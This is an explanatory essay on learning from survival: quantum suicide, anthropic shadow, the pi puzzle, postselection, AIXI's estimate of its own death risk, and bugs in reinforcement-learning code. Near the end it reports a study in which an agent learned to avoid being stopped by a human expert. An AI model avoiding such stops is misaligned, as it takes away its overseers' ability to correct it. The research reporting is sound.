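Tegmark proposed quantum suicide as a test of many worlds. A gun measures a particle at each pull of the trigger, fires on one result and only clicks on the other. The experimenter first tests it on a sandbag and hears a random mixture of bangs and clicks. Her assistant then pulls the trigger ten more times with her in the line of fire. In a single world, the chance of ten clicks is 1/1,024. On many worlds, according to Tegmark, she is certain to hear them, so she can reject the single-world theories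 with 99.9% confidence. A Bayesian who accepted his two figures would multiply the odds of many worlds by 1,024, which would turn odds of 100 to 1 against into about 10 to 1 in favour. David Lewis drew the same conclusion about a pedestrian who survives on a busy road, calling such a survival "excellent evidence" that every outcome occurs (quoted in *Expecting Immortality*).

### "Somebody survived" and "I survived"

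Papineau (2004) rejected this inference in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, as O'Brien explains in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*. If many worlds is true, somebody will certainly hear ten clicks, but the agent is no likelier to be the one who hears them. The branch with ten clicks has a weight of 1/1,024, which is also the chance of ten clicks in a single world, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and hearing ten clicks doesn't favor either theory.

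Reasoning from "somebody heard ten clicks" would make evidence for many worlds far too easy to find. Suppose the agent, at no risk to her life, measures ten particles that are each equally likely to come out "up" or "down". Whatever sequence she records had a 1 in 1,024 chance if there is only one world, but somebody was certain to record it if many worlds is true. By the same reasoning, her results would multiply the odds of many worlds by 1,024, whatever they were.

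Believers in many worlds also need to reason from "I saw this", not just "somebody saw this", to learn anything from experiments. Mallah describes a device set at one of two angles. At the first angle, "up" gets 90% of the branch weight, and at the second it gets 10%. Bob sees "up" and concludes that the device is probably at the first angle. If he reasoned only that somebody saw "up", he would learn nothing, since somebody sees it at either angle. Papineau and Durà-Vilà, in *A thirder and an Everettian*, report that believers in many worlds disagree about what justifies such probabilities but agree on the numbers. For example, they agree that before a measurement with two equally weighted results, an observer should give each a probability of 1/2, even though both will occur.

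O'Brien agrees that she learns something from an ordinary measurement at the desk, because she could have found herself on a branch with another sequence. He thinks death is different if it comes at the moment of branching, because there is then no other branch on which she could have found herself. So if many worlds is true, she learns no more from "I am the survivor" than from "there is a survivor", which was certain on many worlds and very unlikely if there is only one world.

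This is the renormaliser's step again, taken after the event. It produces evidence only if she leaves death out on one theory and counts it on the other:

| How she treats death | Chance of ten clicks on many worlds | Chance in a single world | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it on both theories | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1 |
| Leaves it out on both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves it out on many worlds only | 1 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 |

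O'Brien justifies the last row by arguing that only many worlds guarantees the agent a successor. But this works only if death is immediate, because during any delay she would have to think she was probably on a doomed branch. O'Brien calls this a powerful objection, although he doubts that there is always a delay. It would be strange if the same ten escapes favored many worlds by a factor of 1,024 when death is instant but were no evidence for it when death takes a minute.

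### The parallel with fine-tuning

O'Brien mainly argues that Papineau's objection has an unwelcome consequence. Many physicists think that life could not exist if the constants of physics were even slightly different. One explanation is that there are many universes with different constants, so some were bound to permit life, and we could only find ourselves in one of those. In 2000, the philosopher Roger White objected that this explains why some universe permits life but not why this one does. Suppose each universe has a one in a million chance of permitting life. If there are ten million universes, at least one almost certainly does, but the chance that this one does is still one in a million.

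White and Papineau both insist on using the more specific evidence, about "this universe" or "I", and O'Brien concludes that their arguments either both succeed or both fail. White's argument has able defenders but remains controversial. Accepting it would be awkward for Carroll, Wallace and Papineau himself, who have all shown some sympathy for explaining the constants by many universes.

One difference is that the experimenter existed before the test and could ask whether she would survive it, whereas nobody existed before the constants were settled. O'Brien answers that this reply depends on a theory of personal identity. Many of these writers follow Parfit, for whom every successor who continues her mental life has an equal claim to be her. On that view, O'Brien argues, the survivor learns nothing from "I am the survivor". Papineau's objection works better on David Lewis's theory, on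 which she learns which branch she was on all along. But O'Brien offers the same theory to critics of the lethal gamble, and it requires a hidden fact about who is who.

Mallah reaches Papineau's conclusion without relying on a hidden fact about identity. He asks what share of all conscious experience, weighted by branch, is of a given kind. If 200 people out of 10 billion try quantum suicide with an even chance of dying, about 100 will survive. The probability of being one of those survivors is about 1 in 100 million, whether there is one world or many, so finding oneself among them favours neither theory. This answers O'Brien's charge that a critic needs such a fact, since Mallah compares experiences and doesn't track anyone through time.

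Mallah's rule also separates two cases that O'Brien links, the physical constants and survival. A single universe would probably have no observers, whereas many universes would include observers, all of them living where the constants permit life. Mallah therefore accepts the constants as evidence for many universes of some kind but denies that survival is evidence for many worlds.

Mallah allows an exception for someone who is the only observer that ever exists, survives many runs of the test and then lives for a long time. If she survives ten runs and then lives as long as she had before, his rule favours many worlds by only about 2 to 1. If she lives a thousand times as long, it favours many worlds by about 500 to 1. In a single world, she had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having any later years. If many worlds is true, she certainly has them, though at 1/1,024 of the weight, and enough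 of them can make up a large share of all experience. Someone who uses the self-indication assumption would still get a ratio of 1, because the expected amount of later experience is the same on both theories. Mallah adds that even this lone survivor has no reason to repeat the test, since each further run would halve her remaining weight.

Even if survival did favour a theory with many trials, that theory wouldn't have to be many worlds. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* makes this point about the existence of life. It applies equally to the experimenter, because an infinite universe full of distant copies of her would also guarantee a survivor.

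### What the assistant should conclude

Tegmark thought that the survivor would convince herself of many worlds but could never convince anyone else, since her assistant would find her dead on almost all branches. Peter Lewis similarly suggested that nobody could test the theory publicly, though Papineau found Lewis's argument inconclusive.

On the rare branch where she survives, the assistant has seen an event with a probability of 1/1,024 under either theory, so he learns nothing about many worlds. But as with the failing collider, a long enough run should make him suspect a hidden cause. The gun might contain a sensor that stops it from firing at people, which the sandbag test would not have revealed. She should suspect this too. Even on Tegmark's reasoning, a sensor and many worlds both make the clicks certain, so no number of clicks can favour one over the other.

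The survivor and her assistant should agree about many worlds if they began with the same odds and have told each other everything they saw. Her only additional evidence is then "I am the one who was in danger". Suppose that 1,024 women take the test. The average number of survivors is one if there is a single world, and it is also one under many worlds when the branches are weighted. So if the two theories were equally likely to begin with, survivors who become convinced of many worlds are right only half the time.

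O'Brien could reply that if many worlds is true, all 1,024 women have a surviving successor, and that weighting them is a mistake. But Bob needed the weights to learn anything about the angle of his device, so O'Brien would have to explain why they matter in Bob's case but not in this one.

In O'Brien's story of the fusion reactors, the whole world is in danger, so nobody can observe from safety. Some of his physicists at first suspect an error in their theory, but they drop the idea too easily. If the theory predicts that the world will end within minutes and it has lasted twenty years, an error is far more probable than that much luck, even if the chance of one was initially only one in a billion.

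### A guess about π

Someone who is certain of surviving may also try to infer from her survival what the world must be like. Miller and Turchin test this idea in *Quantum Immortality* with a puzzle they also discuss in a journal article (Turchin and Miller, 2025). Before going to sleep, a woman guesses the tenth digit of π, which she doesn't know. While she sleeps, a machine tosses seven quantum coins and kills her unless her guess is right or all seven coins land heads.

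The guess has a 1/10 chance of being right and the coins have a 1/128 chance of all landing heads, so her chance of surviving is

1/10 + 9/10 × 1/128 = 0.107

If she wakes, the probability that she guessed correctly is 0.1 divided by 0.107, or about 93%. This is ordinary learning from survival, because a correct guess was certain to save her and a wrong one had only a 1 in 128 chance of doing so.

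The difficulty arises if she believes in quantum immortality. Before going to sleep, she is certain she will wake, and she can work out that she will then be 93% confident in her guess. If she already knows what she will reasonably believe tomorrow, it seems she should believe it now. But she has learned nothing about π. The digit is also the same on every branch, so she can't hope that her consciousness will follow the branches on which she guessed correctly.

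An ordinary Bayesian doesn't have this problem, because she isn't certain that she will wake. She has a 10.7% chance of waking with 93% confidence, and if she doesn't wake, her guess was wrong. Averaging over both possibilities gives 10%, which is where she started. A believer has to choose between two ways of rescaling, once over all the ways of being alive tomorrow or separately at each danger:

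| | Confidence in the guess before sleeping | Confidence after waking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian | 10% | 93% |
| Believer who rescales once | 93% | 93% |
| Believer who rescales at each danger | 10% | 10% |

Miller and Turchin describe rescaling once as biting the bullet. Rescaling would let her learn a mathematical fact just by going to bed. With twenty coins instead of seven, she could be 99.999% sure of the digit. Worse, she would be equally sure whichever digit she had chosen, so she would have to think that her choice somehow tracked the digits of π.

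Rescaling at each danger avoids this. She reasons that her guess is probably wrong and that, if it is, the coins will save her. Survival is then certain either way, so it gives her no evidence about the guess. The drawbacks are that she has to go to sleep about 90% confident that seven fair coins will all land heads, and that she will be badly wrong about how people survive. Suppose 12,800 people take the test, each guessing a different unknown digit. About 1,280 guess correctly and live. Of the 11,520 who guess wrongly, about 90 live because of the coins. Over 93% of the survivors therefore guessed correctly, and anyone who bets as if the figure were 10% will lose heavily.

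Miller and Turchin see another problem. If probabilities depend on the path by which someone came to exist, two people in exactly the same state can have different chances of being "me". Ten copies made directly from one person would each have a 1 in 10 chance, but if each copy were made from the last, the tenth would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance. A commenter on their post replies that this is not unusual. If a coin toss decides whether you draw from a bag with one red ball or a bag with 1,000 blue ones, the chance of red is 1/2, however many blue balls there are. The commenter is right that histories can affect probabilities, but that doesn't help the believer with the 12,800 sleepers.

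Miller and Turchin also consider giving up on such estimates, or ignoring quantum immortality. They find giving up unsatisfactory because people need to know why they are likely to survive in order to plan for it. Ignoring quantum immortality is easier to accept. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning gives an answer at every stage, so the puzzle is better evidence against certainty of survival than against Bayesian reasoning. To make the same point, another commenter jokes that someone who has never received a fedora could suppose that quantum mechanics only lets them experience the branches without one. People can experience owning a fedora but not being dead, but it doesn't follow from this difference that the weight of the fatal branches moves to the others.

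### Computing by discarding outcomes

Computer scientists have worked out how much a machine could compute if it could discard outcomes in this way, an ability they call postselection. A program specifies a result, and the machine ignores every run without that result and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The mathematics does not involve anyone dying, and nobody knows how to build such a machine.

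Suppose a logical formula has 50 yes-or-no inputs and we want to know whether any combination makes it true. The machine guesses all 50 inputs with quantum coins and keeps the run if the formula comes out true. It also keeps a run with a wrong guess if another 100 coins all land heads. If exactly one combination works, the run that finds it has a weight of 1/2^50, while the runs that the extra coins save have a combined weight of about 1/2^100. Among the surviving runs, the odds are then about 10^15 to 1 that the machine has found the combination. If no combination works, only the extra coins can save a run, so a surviving run with a wrong guess is excellent evidence that no combination works.

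Problems whose solutions are easy to check, as in this example, make up the class NP. Scott Aaronson proved in *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* (2005) that quantum computers with postselection could do even more. They could solve exactly the problems in the class PP in a reasonable number of steps, meaning one that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is in PP if a program that tosses coins can answer it in a reasonable number of steps and be right even slightly more than half the time. A typical example is whether a formula is true for more than half of all possible combinations of inputs. With 50 inputs, the margin might be a single combination out of about 10^15, which ordinary sampling could not detect in a reasonable time.

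The extra coins serve the same purpose as the seven coins in the π puzzle, and the result again depends on when the weights are rescaled. The machine gets its power from rescaling once, after all the coins have landed. A believer who rescaled at each step would expect a wrong guess first and then 100 heads, and would gain nothing. On a real quantum computer, the run with the answer keeps its original tiny weight, and on almost every branch the user gets nothing useful. Aaronson's theorem shows how much information a person would gain if discarding the fatal branches moved their weight to the others, but it doesn't refute quantum immortality.

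### Signs of survival to come

Miller devised the π puzzle with AI in mind. He imagines someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI does not threaten humanity's existence, and that otherwise humanity has a 1 in 128 chance of surviving it. By the same calculation as before, if humanity survives, the probability that the danger was never real is about 93%. A believer who rescales at each danger would instead be 90% confident that the danger is real and that she will survive by extraordinary luck.

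Miller and Turchin suggest that the choice could affect investments and reputations. Shares in a company that relies on AI might do best if the pessimist is right about how powerful AI will become but humanity gets lucky. People who gave warnings would also look wise after a lucky escape and foolish if there had been no danger. An investor who benefits only if she is alive can reasonably plan for the futures in which she survives without being certain that she will. She should use the 93% when planning her pension and the original probabilities when deciding how hard to work on preventing a catastrophe.

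Turchin goes further with what he calls the "future anthropic shadow", in which events today are signs that one will survive a later catastrophe. He and Miller quote a 2022 social media post about computer chips. It argued that if AI could cause human extinction but needed a great deal of computing power, people should be more likely to find themselves in worlds where something keeps chips scarce, such as demand from cryptocurrency miners, a pandemic or a war over Taiwan. This differs from the original anthropic shadow, which concerns disasters missing from the past.

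Karlin bases a forecast on this idea in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*. He argues that if AI is close, dangerous and hard to control, we should take seriously the possibility that by the early 2030s a catastrophe short of extinction will set it back. He thinks the most likely catastrophes are a war between the United States and China and a biological attack linked to AI. He guesses that a conventional war would delay advanced AI by about five years and a nuclear war by several decades. Karlin assumes for the sake of argument that the shadow extends into the future, and acknowledges that philosophers dispute this.

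A count shows what is wrong with the basic version. Take 1,000 worlds like ours, 100 of which have a chip shortage. Suppose that half of the worlds with a shortage survive AI, but only 5% of the others do:

| | Worlds today | Worlds that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shortage | 100 | 50 |
| No shortage | 900 | 45 |

About 53% of the surviving worlds will have had a shortage. But the catastrophe hasn't removed any worlds yet, so all 1,000 contain people today, and only 10% of them will have a shortage. Someone alive now therefore has no reason to put the probability of a shortage at 53%. If she does see one, it is good news for an ordinary reason, because it raises her world's chance of survival from 9.5% to 50%.

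One commenter compares a believer in quantum immortality to a prediction-market trader whom a genie has told that she will live forever. If the trader thinks a war over Taiwan would improve her chances of survival, she should buy shares that pay out if the war happens, and she needs no special theory of observers to reach that conclusion. This is a fair description of the reasoning, but the believer has only her belief in quantum immortality to rely on, not a genie's assurance.

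The shadow is also hard to test. Miller and Turchin mention that Nvidia seemed likely to produce 3 million of its advanced H100 processors in 2024, which hardly suggests a shortage. But they also allow for a "logical" shadow, in which the sign of survival would be AI reaching diminishing returns or a safety method working unexpectedly well. If war, scarce chips, disappointing AI and successful safety research would all be signs of future survival, almost any news could count as a sign.

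Karlin treats the present moment as a random draw from all possible moments of experience, past, present and future, so worlds with long and populous futures count for more. His argument doesn't rely on quantum immortality. But we also know how early we are. As in the case of Jacob, whose coin decided how many people would exist, someone who doesn't know who she is may favour the possibility with more people, but she has to reverse that adjustment when she learns that she is one of the early ones. A defender of anthropic shadow, commenting on the Miller and Turchin post, proposes making the first adjustment without the second. Another commenter replies that anyone who did this would expect to predict fair coins better than chance, and would lose money betting on them.

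Karlin also supposes that surviving worlds will contain memories or simulations of their past. If enough simulations are detailed enough to contain conscious people, most people with our experiences could be in worlds that have already survived, and early position would no longer cancel the first adjustment. The shadow would then have a basis, but it would depend on how many such simulations there will be, and we can infer very little about that from a chip shortage.

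## What does a learning agent come to believe about its own death?

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, is precise enough for researchers to prove what it would believe after surviving a danger. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. But it starts with no theory of observers or of many worlds, so it is a good test of whether learning from experience alone leads to either of the two habits, ignoring past survival or leaving out future death.

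### Probability that goes missing

At each step, AIXI chooses an action and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each extra bit of length halves the weight. After every percept, it updates these weights by Bayes's rule and chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, counting distant rewards for less. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this is optimal on average. Other agents may do better in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward averaged over all of them with AIXI's initial weights.

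*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside. Nothing in the game can rewrite the player, and the game can end the player's part only by sending nothing more to the screen.

AIXI has to allow for this, because a program can halt or run forever without producing another percept, and no general method can identify all such programs in advance. Suppose a program gives a probability of 0.6 to one percept, 0.3 to another and 0.1 to no further output. The probabilities of the percepts add up to only 0.9. Mathematicians call an assignment whose probabilities may fall short of 1 in this way a semimeasure, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as giving the probabilities of a sequence that may stop. The shortfall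 is the semimeasure loss:

loss = 1 − the sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this loss as the agent's estimate of its probability of dying. In their framework, an agent is a rule that turns a history of percepts into an action, so if the next percept never arrives, the agent never acts again.

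### The value of being dead

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI values death, in this sense, exactly as it would value entering a permanent state in which every reward is 0. The value of a plan is a sum of possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability. Death removes later rewards from this sum, while the permanent state sets them to 0, so the total is the same and the agent makes the same choices. AIXI therefore takes death into account without having any concept of it. Unlike the renormaliser, it gives every later reward less weight when there is a chance of dying first.

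But giving death a value of 0 is a hidden assumption. Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change which plan an agent of this kind prefers, since it changes the value of every plan equally. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per step for working well and 0.2 for working badly, and its designer subtracts 1 from both. The rewards become −0.2 and −0.8, and working well is still better by 0.6. But a dead agent has no rewards to subtract from, so death stays at 0 and goes from the worst outcome to the best. The woman with $300,000 avoided this problem because she moved the value of death along with everything else when she chose a new zero.

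The formal results concern an agent that already knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative and at least one available action has some value, it will not take an action that is certain to kill it at once. If its rewards are always negative, it will take such an action whenever it can. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous in its own way.

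Much simpler agents show the same effect. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) describes programs trained to balance a simulated double pendulum, using the common rule that everything after a failure is worth 0. With positive rewards, one algorithm scored about 5,500 on average. When Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, so that none was positive, its score fell to about 36, because letting the pendulum fall had become the quickest way to stop losing points.

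*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) reports something similar for a simulated agent that tries to minimise penalties and dies when it runs out of energy. With no penalty for death, the agent was "rewarded for starving" over a range of settings. With a penalty of 1,382, it lived much longer but kept to a small part of its surroundings. With a penalty of 100, it survived and explored. A designer who doesn't specify a value for death still gives it one implicitly, and that value may be a bad one.

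### Forty-four narrow escapes

AIXI also has to learn how dangerous its environment is. Martin and colleagues compare its belief in a risky environment with its belief in a safe twin, which they construct by removing the chance of death at every step and scaling up the probabilities of the remaining percepts until they add up to 1. The renormaliser uses the same arithmetic to make choices, but here it describes a world the agent might be in.

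Each step that the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment against its twin by the probability of surviving that step in the risky one. If the risk is 10% per step and the agent starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the risky environment, the odds after *n* steps are

99 × 0.9^*n* to 1

| Steps survived | Odds, risky to safe | Probability of the risky environment | Estimated risk of the next step | Agents in the risky environment still alive |
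|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99% | 9.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 35 to 1 | 97% | 9.7% | 35% |
| 22 | 9.7 to 1 | 91% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 44 | 0.96 to 1 | 49% | 4.9% | 1% |
| 66 | 1 to 11 | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 88 | 1 to 107 | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

After 44 steps, the agent assigns about equal probability to the two environments. If it is in the risky one, its chance of dying on the next step is still 10%. Only about 1% of agents that start in the risky environment survive 44 steps.

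Martin and colleagues prove that these odds never rise, and that they fall whenever the agent survives a step that could have killed it in the risky environment. The agent therefore thinks it is safer the more danger it has survived. They also prove that, along the path AIXI actually takes, its estimate of its chance of dying tends to 0 whatever the true risk.

They find this counterintuitive and attribute it to an observation selection effect. It's true that only the agent's own death could raise the odds of the risky environment, and that the agent can't learn from its death, but this doesn't bias its estimates. AIXI is an ordinary Bayesian, like the first of the three agents with the five-use device, and its estimates match the proportions among survivors. If 99% of agents start in risky environments, about 49% of those still alive after 44 steps are in one.

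The belief can move in only one direction, but this isn't suspicious because, as in the puzzle about π, the agent doesn't know beforehand that it will survive to become more confident. If it dies, its environment was certainly the risky one, and averaging over both possibilities gives the 99% it started with.

The result about the limit is also less alarming than it sounds, because very few agents would live forever while wrongly believing they are safe. An agent that faces a 10% risk of death at every step dies at its tenth step on average, and it will almost certainly die long before its estimate of the risk gets close to 0. An agent has a real chance of living forever only if the risks it faces shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and in that case the true risk also tends to 0.

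A few lucky survivors will still become too confident, and how soon they do depends on the initial weights. If the program for the safe twin is 20 bits longer than the program for the risky environment, AIXI starts at odds of about a million to 1 in favour of the risky one. The odds become even after about 132 steps, and only about one agent in a million survives that long.

AIXI's weights may still be wrong, because the length of a program may be a poor guide to how common deadly environments are. If deadly environments are more common than AIXI assumes, it will lower its estimate of the risk of death too early. But any Bayesian who starts with the wrong odds has this problem, and ignoring the evidence of survival wouldn't solve it.

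### The cliff it never jumps off

AIXI's growing confidence applies only to actions it has taken. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an environment with two actions, one always safe and the other equivalent to jumping off a cliff. An agent that receives positive rewards and expects the jump to kill it will never jump. It would survive each safe step whether or not the cliff is deadly, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that a jump would kill it, the odds will still be 99 to 1 after a million safe steps.

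Such an agent can expect to live forever without thinking it is immortal. It believes it will never die because it believes it will never jump. To become sure the cliff is harmless, it would have to jump and survive.

This limits how reckless AIXI can become. An agent that has survived 88 steps of one danger should be relaxed about that danger, but it has learned about others only if some of its hypotheses link them. Surviving a meal of one kind of wild mushroom is some evidence that similar mushrooms are safe, but hardly any that cliffs are. The drawback is that unwarranted fears last as long as justified ones, because an agent that never tests a cliff painted on the floor will never find out that it isn't real.

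### When rescaling makes the lethal action better

The form of AIXI that Martin and colleagues study has neither of the two habits, since it learns from its survival and counts its death. But normalizing its probabilities can introduce the second habit. Probabilities that sum to less than 1 are awkward to work with, so theorists usually divide each one by their total, a step named after Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory. In the earlier example, 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3, which removes the missing 0.1 that represented the chance of death.

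If the aim is prediction, there is a good reason to make the universal predictor's probabilities add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter consider a sequence in which every second symbol copies the one before it, while an adversary chooses the rest. Without the change, the predictor can fail to learn this simple rule, but with it the predictor always succeeds.

Rescaling is dangerous when the missing probability is a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe a "perilous" environment with two actions in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives. A reward counts for 1/2 of its value at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on.

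An agent that always takes action 1 gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which adds up to 1. An agent that always takes action 2 has only a 1/2 chance of receiving the first reward, a 1/4 chance of receiving the second and a 1/8 chance of receiving the third. The last column below shows how the same plan looks to an agent that removes the chance of termination and rescales:

| Step | Always action 1 | Always action 2, loss counted | Always action 2, rescaled |
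|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Third | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/4 |
| All steps | 1 | 2/3 | 2 |

If the agent counts the loss, the safe plan is worth 1 and the risky plan 2/3. Rescaling raises the risky plan's value to 2, so the agent takes the lethal action at every step. Half of such agents get nothing, and fewer than one in a thousand survive ten steps.

An agent that counts the loss would still choose action 2, for its larger reward, if the probability of ending the interaction were below 1/3. The rescaling agent would choose action 2 at any risk short of certain termination, because rescaling removes the risk from its calculation.

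The rescaling agent plans as if it were in the safe twin, although it knows it is in the risky environment. This is a different mistake from believing, after 44 escapes, that the environment may well be safe. The rescaling agent can make its mistake without having survived anything, and even if it knows that action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction.

### Is the missing probability really death?

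Hutter helped develop the interpretation of the loss as death, but he and Wyeth now say they know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. The loss arises because some of the programs AIXI uses to make predictions stop producing output. Suppose you ask ten weather forecasters for tomorrow's temperature and one doesn't reply. You could sensibly average the other nine forecasts, but it would be absurd to conclude that there is a one in ten chance of there being no tomorrow.

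The video-game picture supports this doubt. AIXI considers programs that produce its percepts, and it doesn't model itself as a machine inside the world that could be smashed. A program that simulates the machine being smashed could stop sending percepts at that point or send a blank screen forever, and only stopping creates any loss.

Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. The agent then has no opinion about how to divide it among the possible ways its history could continue. It has a family of probability distributions, called a credal set, rather than a single one, and it needs a rule for choosing a plan when they disagree. One cautious rule values each plan by the lowest expected total that any distribution in the family gives it.

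If no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros. The cautious rule then gives the same values as the interpretation of the loss as death, so an agent could avoid lethal actions without anyone deciding what the loss means. In the perilous environment, however, the lowest reward is 1. At every step after the interaction has ended, the cautious agent still credits itself with that much, which adds another 2/3 to the value of the risky plan:

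| How the agent treats the missing probability | Value of the safe plan | Value of the risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| As death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| As ignorance, worst case, with 0 a possible reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| As ignorance, worst case, with 1 the lowest reward | 1 | 4/3 |
| As something to ignore, by rescaling | 1 | 2 |

If the loss really is death, even a cautious agent takes the lethal action in the third case, because it prepares only for the worst that could happen to a living agent, and dying is worse than that.

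Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies this sort of pessimism, and they leave open the possibility of a well-founded way to rescale. Rescaling is reasonable when a hypothesis has merely failed to make a prediction, but it is disastrous if the hypothesis predicts the agent's death. An agent can't tell which has happened from the size of the loss. A designer could distinguish the two cases by representing death as an explicit state with its own value, so that rescaling any remaining loss doesn't remove that state.

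### When a program forgets to mark the end

Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently from AIXI. Unlike AIXI, a program in training can learn from its deaths. When a simulated robot falls over, the training software records the fall, stands the robot back up and lets it try again. The program therefore has plenty of evidence about which actions are fatal, but it can still make the forward-looking mistake if its software handles that evidence badly.

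Many of these programs keep an estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation. After each step they move the old estimate towards a target:

target = reward just received + discount × estimated value of the next situation

If the step was fatal, no more rewards will follow, so the target should be the reward alone. Programmers usually handle this with a flag that marks the end of an episode and removes the second term of the target. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns that a program without this correction learns "fake continuation values" for the time after the end. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) lists a missing terminal state among 11 types of fault found in real programs.

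Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent continue, while another gives a reward of 2 and kills it, and the discount factor is 0.9. Always taking the safe action is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, and the fatal action is worth 2. Without the flag, an agent that can't distinguish the situation after death from the one before it will come to value the fatal action at 20, because 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, and the safe one at only 1 + 0.9 × 20, or 19. It takes the fatal action and gets 2 instead of 20. More training doesn't correct this, because the agent's records contain no step that begins after death and could show that the later rewards never came.

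Kobayashi tested software that does nothing special at the end of an episode. On the double pendulum with positive rewards, one algorithm's average score fell from about 5,500 to about 1,000. Another did slightly better, perhaps because it keeps two estimates of each value and uses the lower one. The fault can therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

Kobayashi also trained a real robot to swing from a bar. An episode ended in failure if any motor drew more than one ampere, but the reward didn't depend on the current. When failures got no special treatment, the robot kept overloading its motors, because nothing in its estimates marked an overload as bad. When everything after a failure was valued at 0, the robot learned to fail as quickly as possible, because the rewards were negative. It learned to swing only when Kobayashi set a low value on what followed a failure.

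Marking every ending as death would also be a mistake. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes episodes that end because of something in the environment, such as a fall, from those that end only because the experimenter's time is up. In the second case the agent could have continued, so the target should include the value of the next situation. With this rule, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. When the time limit was a real part of the task, a robot that received the remaining time as an input learned to throw itself forward at the end, because falling after the last step did not reduce its reward.

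In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) compared three ways of handling crashes while training a simulated model car that could recover and drive on. One treated a crash as the end, another treated recovery as instantaneous, and the third counted the time recovery took. They tested the cars on three tracks, ending each run at the first crash. Cars trained with instantaneous recovery crashed in every run, compared with 70% to 87% of runs for those trained to treat a crash as the end and 3% to 33% for those trained with recovery time counted. Treating recovery as instantaneous was only slightly inaccurate in training, where a crash delayed the car by a few seconds, but it produced a driver unfit for a test in which a crash was final.

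The opposite error makes an agent put too much weight on continuing. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could stop an agent that was about to go wrong. When the software treated each stop as the end of all future reward, the agent learned to avoid being stopped above all else, even though stops carried no penalty, and its success rate at the task collapsed. The remedy was to treat a stop as an interruption and still count the value of what would have come next.

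## Would an agent's own reflection correct the error?

A program with a missing end-of-episode flag can't detect the fault, because it never examines the rule it uses to handle death. An agent that can think about its own reasoning can compare what it would have planned before the danger began with what it is inclined to do now that it has survived. If the two differ, and nothing has happened that the plan didn't account for, its reasoning has gone wrong somewhere.

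*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) uses a principle of this kind in a theory of choice that assigns no probabilities to self-locating beliefs. An agent can commit itself to a later decision, for instance by leaving money in escrow, unless its later self will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences. An agent has reason to want such consistency because outsiders can profit if its preferences change predictably, by buying something from it now and selling it back later for more.

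### A ghost that can only wait

There is a short argument, based on planning ahead, that death needs no special rule of inference. Suppose that an agent, instead of dying, becomes a ghost that experiences nothing and can only do nothing at every later step. Everything else stays the same, including the value the agent places on each outcome. An idle ghost has the same effect on the world as a dead agent, so every plan keeps its value and the best plan is the same. But in the ghost version the agent never stops existing, so it has no reason to ignore the dangers it has survived. Its best plan uses ordinary learning, and therefore so does the best plan of an agent that can die.

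The device that is either safe or kills half the time shows what a worse plan costs. Suppose that before each use the agent names a probability *p* that this use will kill it, and a friend then receives

1,000 × (1 − (*p* − *x*)²) dollars

where *x* is 1 if the agent dies and 0 if it lives. The friend gets the money in either case, and the agent wants the friend to have as much as possible. On average, the payment is highest when *p* is the true probability given the evidence. An agent planning for the sixth use will therefore decide to name 1/66. The non-learner names 1/4, which costs the friend about $55 on average whenever there is a sixth use.

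The argument holds the value of dying fixed. One objection is that a ghost might still feel something. An agent that expected a miserable afterlife would plan differently, but only because the misery changes that value.

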